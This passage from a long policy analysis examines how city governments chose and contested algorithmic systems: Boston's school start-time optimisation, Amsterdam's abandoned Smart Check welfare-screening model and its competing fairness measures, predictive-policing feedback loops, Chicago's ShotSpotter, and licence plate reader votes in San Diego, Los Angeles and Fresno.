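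Ito believes people who understood the plan's aims would have agreed it was better overall. Some might have, but a parent whose child would start school at 7:15 already understood the part that mattered most to them. Ellen Goodman, the law professor who wrote The Regulatory Review's account, by contrast accepts that the change may have been unacceptable to too many families however well the district explained it. Better consultation would probably have been most useful for finding out how much families disliked disruption while the district could still change the plan.

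Some people think the algorithm became a scapegoat. Protesters carried signs reading "Families over algorithms", and QUEST, a parents' group, asked in *Don’t blame the algorithm for doing what Boston school officials asked* (2017) why algorithms got the blame for political decisions. Officials had chosen the aims, so the criticism of the software was partly misplaced. But dislike of algorithms can't be the main reason the plan failed, since the district kept bus routes designed by the same team. The routes saved money without making the average ride longer, whereas the new timetable would have changed when thousands of people got up.

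Disruption is the most convincing explanation, and weak consultation helps explain why the district underestimated it. The protesting families knew about burdens that the model left out, so Bertsimas and colleagues are too dismissive when they conclude that algorithms let leaders avoid "the political whims of special interest groups". They do acknowledge that some of the families' concerns were legitimate and could become new objectives for the model. Adding those objectives would not have made everyone happy, because a timetable that changed less would also have kept more of the existing unfairness.

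### What efficient options can show a council

A plan is efficient if no other available plan does better on one aim without doing worse on another. Software can find many such plans and show a council what it would give up by choosing each one. Without this information, a council could easily reject an improvement that requires giving up little or promise one that requires giving up a lot. In New York, the simulations suggest that the city could greatly reduce the gap between boroughs by accepting a total cost 1% higher than that of the most efficient plan. In Boston, a similar comparison showed that matching school start times slightly better to families' stated preferences could require dozens more buses and cost tens of millions of dollars.

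But a plan is efficient only with respect to the aims it was judged on. Suppose Boston had also considered a timetable that left 15% of high school students starting before 8:00 and saved $8 million, but changed start times at half as many schools. The proposed timetable was better on both early starts and savings, so software that considered only those two aims would have discarded the alternative before any official saw it. If disruption were also an aim, neither timetable would be better on all three. A council should therefore check the list of aims with the people affected before it lets software narrow the choice.

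The way software searches can hide compromises too. Suppose three timetables have these costs, from 0 (best) to 10 (worst):

| Timetable | Bus cost | Disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Big change | 0 | 10 |
| No change | 10 | 0 |
| Compromise | 6 | 6 |

All three are efficient. But if the software minimises a weighted average of bus cost and disruption, it will never pick the compromise. With any weights, the compromise scores 6 and one of the other two scores 5 or less. A council that tried every possible weight could wrongly conclude that it had to choose between the extremes. If the council asked for the lowest bus cost with disruption no higher than 6, the software would find the compromise.

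San Francisco's officials could set limits like this themselves by ticking boxes in a spreadsheet. The software then produced a new timetable in tens of seconds, compared with 30 minutes in Boston. The researchers accepted a rougher estimate of bus costs to get this speed, which was sensible because officials often notice a missing requirement only when they see a timetable that breaks it.

It is less clear how much the public used these tools. In *Let's Have a Conversation*, Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026) write that parents and principals explored the options, while UVA Darden describes a tool for policymakers. Drossman and colleagues also tested whether a chatbot could help people find a timetable. In nearly 3,500 simulated conversations about ten schools, language models played people such as principals, each with preferences the chatbot had to discover. Conversations led to the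 person's best possible timetable 65% of the time, compared with 17% for a single exchange. This suggests that people may need to see several proposals before they can explain what they want. But the participants were simulated, and each conversation served only one of them, so the test doesn't show how a district should choose when principals prefer conflicting timetables.

Surveys can't settle how to weight competing aims either. *A community-driven optimization framework for redrawing school attendance boundaries* (2025) used survey answers to help set its weights, but one weakness it lists is its limited testing of how those weights affected the results. Councils should ask for such tests, like the ones Liu and Garg ran on their priority weights. If the same plan does well under most reasonable weights, members can spend less time arguing about the exact numbers.

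The council still has to decide who should bear the losses, and whether people have a claim to keep what they have now. A Boston family that arranged its work around a 9:30 start deserves enough notice to make other plans, and perhaps help with childcare. But it doesn't have a permanent right to a convenient time that other families never got. A district could phase in the changes or limit how much any school's start time shifts in one year, and accept smaller savings at first.

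To make this choice well, members need to see a few complete plans, including one that changes little. Each plan should show the results for every neighbourhood and the largest loss anyone would suffer, since an average can hide a school whose start time moves by two hours or a borough that loses its pruning. Families should see the same plans before the vote. In Boston, this would have meant publishing several timetables with every school's start time and giving parents a few weeks to respond before asking the School Committee to choose.

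## Choosing which errors to equalise when screening benefit applicants

A system that screens benefit applications selects people for investigation, which residents would rather avoid, unlike the tree inspections in New York and the start times in Boston. Some of the people it selects will have done nothing wrong, and the city has to decide how to spread the system's mistakes between groups. Amsterdam worked on this problem for years while building Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications, and abandoned it after a live pilot in 2023.

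The city had good reason to be careful. The Dutch national government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who received childcare benefits. Over six years, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

### How Smart Check worked

In Amsterdam, a caseworker checks each welfare application and can pass it to investigators, who may request bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit their home unannounced. Payments may arrive late as a result. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

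The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first check, reduce the number of investigations and increase the share that found a real problem. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the aim was to keep vulnerable people out of debt more than to catch fraudsters, since anyone who is overpaid has to return the money. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 residents from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

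The model scored each application using 15 features, including the applicant's assets, the number of addresses on file and whether they had applied for benefits before. Applications scoring above 0.56 went for further investigation. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features that could stand in for them, such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so that staff could see what had raised a score.

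The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, labelling each case as "investigation-worthy" or not. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis of results the city supplied, describes two weaknesses in this data. The city admitted that the labels depended on subjective judgement, so the model could learn caseworkers' biases. The cases were also unusual, because more than half were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries.

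The fraud label used to train a model can put some groups at a disadvantage. Weerts (2026), in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Netherlands' human rights institute, points out that people whose first language isn't Dutch may make more unintentional mistakes on a form. If a city's definition of fraud doesn't separate mistakes from deception, a model will learn to flag them as likely fraudsters.

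### Four ways to count the same mistakes

The first version of Smart Check produced these results for applicants with and without Dutch citizenship.

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | Flagged applicants, among all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | Wrong flags, among all flags | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | Wrong flags, among all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
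| False positive rate | Wrong flags, among applicants who did not warrant investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |

In the same set of decisions, the false positive share is 29% higher for non-Dutch applicants than for Dutch applicants, and the false positive rate is 70% higher. But the false discovery rate is higher for Dutch applicants, so a defender of the model could say that it treated Dutch people worse.

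There is a reasonable argument for equalising each measure. An investigation is unpleasant whatever it finds, which is a reason to flag every group equally often. Weerts notes that a selective check counts as a disadvantage under Dutch equal treatment law even if no penalty follows, although the government may be able to justify it. An equal false discovery rate makes a flag equally strong evidence against Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. An equal false positive share gives each group as a whole the same burden of pointless investigations, and an equal false positive rate gives honest applicants in each group the same risk of one.

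### Why the measures can't all be equal

Simple arithmetic links the measures:

false positive share = share flagged × false discovery rate

false positive share = false positive rate × (1 − underlying rate)

The underlying rate is the share of a group whose applications really warrant investigation. Among Dutch applicants, false positives made up 13.7% of the group (34.58% × 39.60%). Dividing that by the false positive rate of 25.86% gives the share who did not warrant investigation, 53%, so the underlying rate was 47%. For non-Dutch applicants it was about 60%. Both rates are far above the 7% of beneficiaries that caseworkers flagged, so they describe the cases in this data and not welfare applicants in general. Biased labels may also explain part of the difference between the two groups.

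Suppose a city makes the share flagged and the false discovery rate equal for both groups. The false positive share is then equal too, by the first equation. The second equation defines the false positive rate as the false positive share divided by one minus the underlying rate. If the underlying rates differ, the false positive rates must therefore differ as well, unless the model never flags anyone wrongly.

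The equations rule out full equality but not smaller gaps, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in comparing the trade-off to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing one kind of bias always increases another. If a more accurate model flagged 400 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, 152 of them wrongly, the four Dutch figures would be 40%, 38%, 15.2% and 28.7%, each closer to the non-Dutch figure than before. But a smaller gap is not always an improvement, because in this example 15 more Dutch applicants in every 1,000 would go through a pointless investigation and no non-Dutch applicant would be better off.

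None of the four measures covers the opposite mistake, failing to flag an application that warrants investigation. The figures imply that the first model missed about 56% of these applications among Dutch citizens and 41% among others. If the screening was meant to keep people out of debt, a missed error also harms the applicant, and Dutch citizens faced that harm more often.

### Why Amsterdam chose the false positive share

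The city decided to equalise the false positive share across groups. It reasoned that needless investigations are harmful, so every group should bear them equally. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that measure was more about the model's efficiency than its effect on vulnerable groups.

The false positive share is also easier to calculate, because a city only has to find out which of its flags were wrong. For the false positive rate, it also has to know how many of the people it never flagged had nothing wrong with their applications. Weerts explains that fraud investigators usually have outcomes only for people they have investigated, so they cannot estimate the false positive rate reliably without further assumptions.

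A city could avoid this problem by investigating a random sample of applicants. Algorithm Audit's *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, advice from a Dutch nonprofit on rechecking people who already receive welfare, recommends using random samples alongside profiling. But some of the 14 data professionals Weerts interviewed said that inspectors see little point in checking people who are almost certainly innocent, and that the sample may have to be very large. If 3% of applications had a serious problem, a city would have to investigate about 1,000 people at random to find 30 of them.

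Amsterdam's choice protects groups better than it protects honest individuals. If the false positive share were 14% for both groups, the underlying rates in the table's data would give a false positive rate of 26% for Dutch applicants and 35% for non-Dutch ones. An honest non-Dutch applicant would still run a greater risk because the same number of wrong flags would be spread over fewer honest applicants. For that applicant, the false positive rate is the better measure. A city that can't estimate it can reasonably use the false positive share instead, as long as it also publishes how many people it wrongly flags in each group. Otherwise, someone could make the result look fairer just by investigating more Dutch people.

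### Reweighting the training data

The city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which few governments do before introducing a model. Caseworkers had the opposite bias and more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens.

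To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave more weight to investigation-worthy cases involving people with a Western nationality and less to those involving people with a non-Western nationality. For cases that were not investigation-worthy, they did the reverse.

Suppose the training data has 100 people in each group, and 40 in the Western group and 60 in the non-Western group are worth investigating. Giving these cases a weight of 1.25 in the Western group and 0.83 in the non-Western group makes them count as 50 cases in each. The remaining cases get the reverse weights, 0.83 in the Western group and 1.25 in the non-Western group, so they also count as 50 in each. The model is then much less likely to treat a feature as grounds for investigation merely because it is more common among people with a non-Western nationality.

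Reweighting made the false positive shares of the Western and non-Western groups almost equal on the test data, and the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew. The model already had a higher false positive rate for full-time parents, and that gap grew too. The city didn't notice the change for parents because it hadn't checked their results.

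Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. Checking every such combination soon becomes impossible. Five yes-or-no characteristics make 32 combinations, and the later pilot flagged only 408 applications, or about 13 per combination on average.

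### The live pilot

The city says it ran the pilot from April to August 2023, though Lighthouse Reports dates the start to June. Çapkurt (2025) describes the procedure in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG*. The model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408 of them, or 26%. For each flagged application, an employee went through a six-question checklist, which asked, for example, whether the three data points that contributed most to the score clearly suggested a problem. The employee could then send the application to an investigator or return it for normal processing.

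Applicants could opt out of the scoring, but nobody did. That is weak evidence of consent, since someone who needs money for rent may worry that refusing a fraud check will look suspicious.

The bias returned in the opposite direction. The reweighted model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens than other applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports, investigations mostly increased, and they were hardly more likely than before to find a real problem.

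The city's account is more favourable. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) states that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Çapkurt, citing the city's evaluation, writes that the model selected applications more effectively than caseworkers did. The disagreement is hard to settle because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the old check during the pilot, so there were no caseworker decisions on the same applications to compare. The Pulitzer Center, by contrast, describes a human reviewing each application at the same time. Lighthouse Reports' account of the results is more convincing because it draws on counts of right and wrong flags for each group, but neither account supports the large improvement the city had hoped for.

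### What can and can't be explained

Investigations probably rose because the threshold of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports suggests that it was too low because the model had learned from cases of which more than half were worth investigating. If exactly half were, and the scores were accurate for those cases, a score of 0.56 would mean a 56% chance of a real problem. Among applicants of whom only 7% had a problem, the same evidence would mean a chance of about 9%. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold.

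The reversed bias is much harder to explain. Reweighting may have suited the old cases but overcorrected on new ones, or the people who applied in 2023 may have been different from earlier applicants. Like the caseworkers, the pilot also made more mistakes about women and Dutch citizens. Staff judged which flags were wrong, so their habits may have influenced the result. No published test separates these explanations.

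The difference could also be due to chance. If 200 of the 408 flags were wrong and half of the applicants were women, a 22% difference would mean about 110 wrongly flagged women and 90 wrongly flagged men. Even if the model treated both sexes alike, a difference at least that large would appear about 15% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, the city would have needed about 5,400 applications, more than three times as many as it had.

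Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing. At the pilot's pace, the extra time would have brought the total close to that number, but more real applicants would have been investigated needlessly to improve a model that might never have worked.

The city stopped because it could not rule out bias "with certainty". Çapkurt, vice-chair of the city's personal data commission, objects that nobody can ever do that and that the city should ask how much bias is acceptable. Her commission had approved the project, but her criticism is sound, and caseworkers would fail the same test. A city that wants a usable standard should decide before a pilot how large a gap it will accept and how many cases it needs to measure it.

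### The Participation Council's refusal

Long before the pilot, the people most likely to face these investigations had told the city to stop. In late 2021, staff presented Smart Check to the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 residents and interest group representatives that advised on welfare until 2024. After two more meetings, the council concluded in March 2022 that the city should abandon the project.

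Openresearch.amsterdam lists three objections. The council thought it was discriminatory to treat features such as year of birth as signs of risk. It considered processing so much personal data disproportionate when there were few irregularities to find, and its letter put the share of fraudulent applications at only about 3%. It also worried that the city was using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

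The developers removed age and other potentially discriminatory features and took more care to show that they used personal data responsibly. This addressed much of the first objection. The council's second objection was that the problem was too small to justify profiling every applicant, which no change to the model could address. The city went ahead, and the council stopped taking part.

The elected city council learned about Smart Check even later, in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, said that the city was informing them, not asking them to vote. In early November, de Zwart formally recommended ending the project. He argued that it risked automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown it was necessary. Later that month, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, announced that he was stopping the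 pilot. Two parties asked for a technical session on the evaluation, which took place in March 2024. On April 17, the council agreed with Groot Wassink's decision.

### Whether the process worked

Smart Check's defenders can point out that the safeguards worked as intended. The city tested the model before it affected anyone, found bias, tried to correct it, and ended the project after one pilot, even though it had already spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consulting firm Deloitte. The childcare benefits system, by comparison, harmed families for six years. Through the tests, the city also found bias among caseworkers that it might otherwise never have measured.

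But stopping the model did nothing about that bias. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called the outcome "a bit like no decision", because the city returned to its old process. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare system but has postponed it several times. If the tests were right, women and Dutch citizens still face a disproportionate share of needless investigations.

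The opposing argument is that the city should have stopped in March 2022. The Participation Council spoke for the people who would suffer from the model's mistakes, and it warned of discrimination more than a year before the pilot. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime council member, wanted the city to deal with rising living costs and the constant demand for paperwork instead. Claimants elsewhere have also been more wary of AI decisions than other people.

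De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. A wrong flag would lead to little more than an unnecessary letter, while a missed person would go without money they were owed. The city would therefore have most reason to equalise the share of eligible people the model misses across groups.

De Koning doubts that the Participation Council would ever have accepted Smart Check, whatever the results. Even if that is true, it isn't a good reason to ignore the council's refusal. These residents weren't protecting any advantage by refusing, and Van der Vliet said that they had always considered the existing checks discriminatory too. But 15 people can't speak for every applicant, and a model that worked would have spared some applicants an investigation.

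The refusal should therefore have led to a vote by the elected city council before the model was used on live applications, though it should not have ended the project automatically. Tests on past applications were easier to justify because a flag had no consequences for the applicant, although they still used personal data in a way the Participation Council opposed. Openresearch.amsterdam calls residents' participation crucial to the project, and it did change which features the model used. But the pilot ended 20 months after the Participation Council asked the city to stop, and Groot Wassink cited the risk of discrimination in the results. That left open whether the city may profile every applicant with a model that passes its tests.

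## Deciding on policing and surveillance systems

The residents with the most to lose from policing systems often also have the most to gain, whereas it was unclear what Amsterdam's welfare applicants stood to gain from Smart Check. In *Police Force Size and Civilian Race*, Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues (2022) studied 242 American cities and estimated that each 10 to 17 extra officers prevent about one homicide a year. The per capita benefit was about twice as large for Black residents as for white residents. But bigger forces also made more arrests for minor offences, disproportionately of Black residents.

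The same people can therefore complain of too much policing and too little. In 2015, people in Baltimore protested after Freddie Gray, a 25-year-old Black man, died from injuries he suffered in police custody. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, trace the protesters' anger to heavy surveillance and wrongful arrests in Black neighbourhoods, and also to slow and inadequate responses when residents there called for help. In a Gallup poll from the summer of 2020, 81% of Black Americans wanted police to spend at least as much time in their area as they did then. Residents of the same building may also disagree about policing if some have been robbed repeatedly and others have been repeatedly searched by officers. A city can't assume that residents of a heavily policed neighbourhood want the police to leave,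 or that they will welcome any technology meant to reduce crime.

### How patrol records confirm themselves

Predictive patrol software uses crime records to recommend where officers should go next. PredPol, once the best-known product, treated crimes like earthquakes that cause aftershocks, so each recorded crime temporarily raised the predicted rate in the same area. It used no data on race or income. But some crime records come from officers who discover crimes themselves rather than from residents who call the police, and officers can discover crimes only in places they visit.

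In a 2016 study, Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated PredPol, a predictive policing program, on drug offences in Oakland, California, and compared its predictions with estimates of drug use based on health surveys. In the simulation, the software repeatedly sent officers to the same low-income and minority neighbourhoods, regardless of estimated drug use.

A year later, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explained the result with a simple model in which one officer covers two districts. Each day the officer visits one district, with a probability equal to its share of past records, and adds a record if they find a crime there.

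Suppose East has 60 past records and West has 30, but a visit to either is equally likely to turn up a crime. East gets about two-thirds of the visits, so it also gets about two-thirds of the new records, and the next forecast looks much like the last. The long-run split of visits depends only on the starting records and luck, and West has less than a one in 1,000 chance of ending up with half or more. A police chief who checked the forecasts against new records would find them accurate.

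The model does even worse when crime rates differ slightly. If a visit turns up a crime 10% of the time in one district and 11% in the other, the officer eventually goes only to the second. This takes a very long time in this simple version. If each district began with 50 records, the second would not get twice as many visits as the first until the first had about 51,000 records and the second about 102,000. Software that gives old records less weight can produce the same shift much sooner.

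Calls from residents reduce the problem because they arrive whether or not an officer is nearby. The table applies the formula from Ensign and colleagues to the same two districts, assuming that residents report crimes in proportion to the true rates. The second district has 52% of the crime.

| Weight given to residents' reports | Long-run share of visits to the second district |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
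| 10% | 62% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 100% | 52% |

But residents don't report everything, as New York's fallen trees showed. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and others that used only crimes reported by victims. Districts where victims reported less got fewer predicted hotspots than their crime warranted. A city that relies on calls can therefore avoid sending officers back to places just because they recorded crime there before, and still neglect people who don't trust the police enough to call.

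### Correcting for where officers went

Ensign and colleagues proposed a correction that changes only the records fed into the software. It discards a larger share of the crimes that officers discover in places they visit often. Suppose the officer makes 60 visits to East and 30 to West and finds a crime on a tenth of the visits to each, which gives six records in East and three in West. If the city keeps each East record with probability one-third and each West record with probability two-thirds, it keeps about two from each, which matches the equal crime rates.

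This correction works if the amount of crime found per visit reflects how much crime there is. If officers search more people per visit in East, they will find more drugs there, and the correction will not remove that difference. The correction also assumes that patrols should match each district's share of crime, which is an objective someone has to choose. A city could instead send officers where they would prevent the most shootings, or cap the number of stops in any one district.

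Other researchers have changed the model itself. George Mohler, one of PredPol's developers, added a penalty for sending unequal levels of patrol to different racial groups, which made the model somewhat less accurate. Mohler and colleagues had also run a field trial in Los Angeles in which officers followed the software's 20 hotspots on some days and an analyst's on others. They found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests between the two kinds of days. This is evidence that the software was no worse than the analysts, but both worked from police records, and the trial didn't look for long-term feedback.

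The Baltimore study compares predictive software with hot spots policing, an older method in which police send officers to places with high past crime rates. Semsar and colleagues found bias in both over 300 simulated days. The software was more accurate and on average less biased, but its bias grew faster, so it could become the more biased of the two over a longer period. In some versions trained on all recorded crime from 2018 and 2019, the feedback sent too many officers to white neighbourhoods, the opposite of the Oakland result.

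These simulations depend on assumptions about how officers detect crime, but they still undermine two common arguments. Dropping the software won't by itself remove the bias, because a sergeant with a map of last year's arrests can create the same loop. A city also can't use reports about another city to tell which neighbourhoods its own software will over-police.

### Where predictive policing stands

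PredPol, the product behind the early studies, no longer exists. Los Angeles stopped using it in 2020, and its maker, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. That year, the news organisation The Markup checked 23,631 of its predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 100 matched a crime that was later reported. Patrols may have prevented some of the other predicted crimes, but that is very unlikely to explain more than 23,000 misses.

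Forecasting has continued under other names. Baltimore's police began using predictive models around 2018, and *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) cites a deployed knife crime model from West Midlands Police in England. It also notes that there is little research on how accurate predictive crime maps are.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. For example, a city may not buy software that rates a teenager as a future burglar because of his age and personality. The ban doesn't cover tools that support a human assessment based on objective facts linked to a crime. It also generally doesn't apply to forecasts about places, so a city may still buy a map that predicts where crime will occur and use it to send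 officers to the teenager's street every night.

### Gunshot detection in Chicago

ShotSpotter, the leading gunshot detection system, uses microphones on rooftops and lamp posts. When several microphones pick up a bang, software works out the location from when the sound reached each one, and an employee listens to the recording before alerting the police. Chicago's sensors covered 12 of its 22 police districts, mostly on the South and West Sides, where most of the city's shootings happen and most residents are Black or Latino.

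The city's Office of Inspector General examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Police found evidence of a gun crime after 9.1% of them. Officers recorded 1,056 investigatory stops linked to alerts, and some treated frequent alerts in an area as part of their reason for stopping or searching someone there. A 2024 audit by New York City's comptroller found that officers could confirm a shooting after 13% of alerts in June 2023.

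ShotSpotter's maker has advertised an accuracy of 97%, but it counts an alert as correct unless the police report a mistake, and officers who find an empty street have little reason to report one. The inspector general's lower figure counts only alerts after which police found evidence, but a gunman can drive away without leaving a casing that anyone finds. The true accuracy is probably somewhere in the wide range between these figures. In one respect, the lower figure matters more to residents, because it shows how often officers arrive expecting a gunman and find only people who happen to be outside.

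Faster alerts could save shooting victims, especially as many shootings go unreported. Jillian Carr and Jennifer Doleac estimated in 2016 that people called 911 about only 12% of gunfire in Washington and Oakland. But they counted gunfire using ShotSpotter, so any false alerts would make underreporting look worse than it was.

Those alerts, which fireworks can set off, also take officers away from other calls. Michael Topper and Toshio Ferrazares studied Chicago's rollout and found that dispatchers took about a minute longer to send officers to urgent 911 calls, and officers arrived nearly two minutes later.

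The evidence that ShotSpotter reduces gun violence is disappointing. Doucette and colleagues (2021) compared 68 large American counties from 1999 to 2016 and found no significant effect on gun homicides or arrests. ShotSpotter covers only a few neighbourhoods, so a county-level study could have missed a modest effect. A later evaluation in Kansas City by Eric Piza and colleagues is better suited to the question. Police there collected more ballistic evidence, but the study found no reduction in the number of people shot, which gives little reason to expect a large effect.

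Brandon Johnson promised to end the contract when he ran for mayor in 2023, and the sensors stopped operating in September 2024. Many of the officials who defended the system represented areas that had it. David Moore, whose 17th Ward is on the South Side, led the effort in the city council to keep it. Days before the contract ended, the council voted 33–14 for a measure meant to save the system, one vote short of the 34 needed to override the mayor's promised veto.

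Johnson had a citywide mandate and stronger evidence. Moore and his allies also had a claim to decide, since their constituents hear the gunfire and would bear most of the stops and delays. Letting each ward choose would respect that claim better than a citywide decision, although the city would have to account for the burden of moving officers between wards. But an alderman's support doesn't establish what a ward wants. The people whom officers stop after an alert are often young men, who vote less than the homeowners who ask for more protection.

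### Why San Diego turned off its plate readers

Automated licence plate readers are now the most disputed police technology in American cities. A camera photographs every passing vehicle, software reads the plate, and a database stores it with the time and place. Police can get an alert when a stolen car passes, or search the database later to see where a particular car has been. Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, lets police departments search data from one another's cameras, so a city's readers can become part of a national network.

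On November 16, 2026, San Diego's council voted 7–0, with two members absent, to withdraw the police department's authorisation to use licence plate readers, ending a 2023 contract with Flock. A separate 5–2 vote withdrew authorisation for the streetlight cameras that carried them, according to NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026). The city appears to be the largest in the country to shut off such a network. By noon the next day, every officer except two administrators had lost access. The city is having Flock erase all data that police have not already saved as evidence, according to a Union-Tribune article reposted in PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026). PANA is an immigrant rights group that campaigned against the cameras.

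Support had been weakening for months, partly over fears that federal immigration agents would use the data. Three council members who had voted for the readers in 2025 changed sides. The first did so in October, and the other two followed after learning that internal affairs investigators had used the readers to track an officer and a domestic violence victim with whom he allegedly had an inappropriate relationship. That gave opponents enough votes to override a veto, and the mayor then said he wouldn't issue one.

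The department replied that it had used the readers in six investigations of specific misconduct allegations, and that its rules allowed this. If so, the rules themselves let police follow a member of the public whom nobody suspected of a crime, which is a worse problem than one officer ignoring the rules. Raul Campillo, one of the members who changed sides, called for an audit of how far the misuse went.

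About a decade ago, San Diego agreed to spend $30 million on streetlight sensors, which its sustainability department had proposed for counting traffic and finding parking spaces. More than a year passed before police realised that 3,000 of the lights contained cameras. They began using the footage in 2018, and the system was switched off in 2020 after a public outcry. The cameras had some successes, and their footage later helped convict a sheriff's deputy who had shot a fleeing man. But residents who had accepted the sensors for parking had never agreed to let police use the cameras.

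### Nine votes out of fifteen in Los Angeles

Three weeks before San Diego's vote, a majority of the Los Angeles council tried and failed to stop a similar system. The police department planned a free three-month trial of 30 streetlight cameras from Axon, another police technology company, in the western San Fernando Valley. The Board of Police Commissioners, which oversees the department, had approved the trial in September. On October 6 the council voted 10–4 to take up that decision, according to *LA City Council to Consider Review of Police Camera Contracts* (2026).

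Hugo Soto-Martinez, a council member, then moved to veto the trial and send it back to the board. Before the trial went ahead, he wanted an independent audit of how police and outside agencies had used plate data, oversight of any sharing, and tighter limits on who could search the data. On October 27 the council voted nine to six for the motion, one short of the ten votes it needed, so the trial went ahead (*Divided Council Approves License Plate-Reader Pilot Program for LA*, 2026; Rainey, 2026, *LA City Council allows LAPD Axon automated license plate reader pilot program*). The council president, who had co-sponsored the motion to take up the case, voted against the veto.

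The trial survived with only six of the council's 15 votes because the board had already approved it, and overturning that approval required two-thirds of the council. Six votes would not have been enough if the trial had needed the council's approval. A two-thirds requirement makes sense when a council reviews a technical decision by an expert board, but here the members disagreed about how much surveillance to accept, which is a question for elected politicians.

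Supporters of the trial had reasonable points. Traci Park said the cameras don't use facial recognition or identify drivers, and that the department needs help because it struggles to recruit officers. John Lee asked for an audit after the trial, before any expansion. Bob Blumenfield, who represents the area where the cameras are going, wanted them. But his constituents' agreement counts for less than a ward's agreement to gunshot sensors would, because plate readers record everyone who drives through. Eunisses Hernandez argued that the cameras could endanger immigrant families, many of whom live in other districts and can't vote in Blumenfield's elections.

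Fresno, California, replaced Flock with another license plate reader company, Axon, after residents had campaigned against Flock for almost a year. On December 3, 2026, the city council unanimously approved a five-year deal with Axon for about $26.6 million, including 88 plate readers. The cameras can't be switched on until the council votes on an ordinance governing their use, according to *Axon cameras in Fresno replace Flock, despite outcry from residents* (Morano, 2026). Mike Karbassi, who is helping to revise the rules, said he could not take away a tool that police use to solve violent crimes: "I don't want that on me." Requiring an ordinance is better than having no rules, but the council will write the rules after committing the money.

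Pflugerville, a Texas city near Austin, acted in the opposite order. It cancelled its Flock contract and then, in October 2026, passed the SAFE Act, which tightens oversight of AI, surveillance tools and data sharing (Leh, 2026, *Pflugerville City Council passes SAFE Act to regulate AI, surveillance*).

### Crimes solved and searches abused

Karbassi's worry is natural, since a council member who removes the cameras may later face the family of a murder victim whose killer the cameras might have helped catch. The evidence on how often cameras make that difference is weak. Flock said in 2024 that its technology helps solve 10% of reported crime in the United States. But the figure came from departments that use its products, and a plate match in a case file doesn't show that detectives would have failed without it.

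Independent studies have found more modest benefits. In an experiment across 30 hot spots in Virginia, published in 2011, Cynthia Lum and colleagues found that patrols with plate readers did not significantly reduce crime. A 2019 study by Christopher Koper and Lum suggested that departments that use readers more may solve more car thefts and robberies. Both studies predate today's dense networks, which may well be more useful to detectives. A city could learn more by switching on its cameras in randomly chosen areas first and comparing the share of cases solved there with the share elsewhere, but none of the four councils required this.

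Most of the data that license plate readers collect has nothing to do with crime. California's state auditor reported in 2020 that Los Angeles police were storing 320 million plate images, and that 99.9% of them showed vehicles that weren't on any wanted list when the camera recorded them. Police rightly reply that they can't know in advance which car will matter, so the system has to track everyone.

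Some officers have searched these records for personal reasons. In metro Atlanta, several have recently faced criminal charges or discipline over alleged personal searches, according to 95.5 WSB's *Atlanta City Council approves new Flock camera regulations despite privacy concerns* (2026). A police chief in Sedgwick, Kansas, searched Flock's cameras 228 times for his former girlfriend and her new partner. Nobody knows how common this is, since a department that never checks its search logs won't find misuse. The news site 404 Media found in 2025 that local police had also run thousands of searches linked to immigration enforcement. Residents would disagree about whether those searches were abuse or ordinary police work.

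Courts may eventually impose their own limits. According to an ordinance before the Anchorage Assembly (2026) in Alaska, the Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* on June 29, 2026, that people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in their location records, even when another party holds the records and they cover only a short period. The case concerned phones, so its effect on plate readers will depend on later rulings.

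### How surveillance ordinances work

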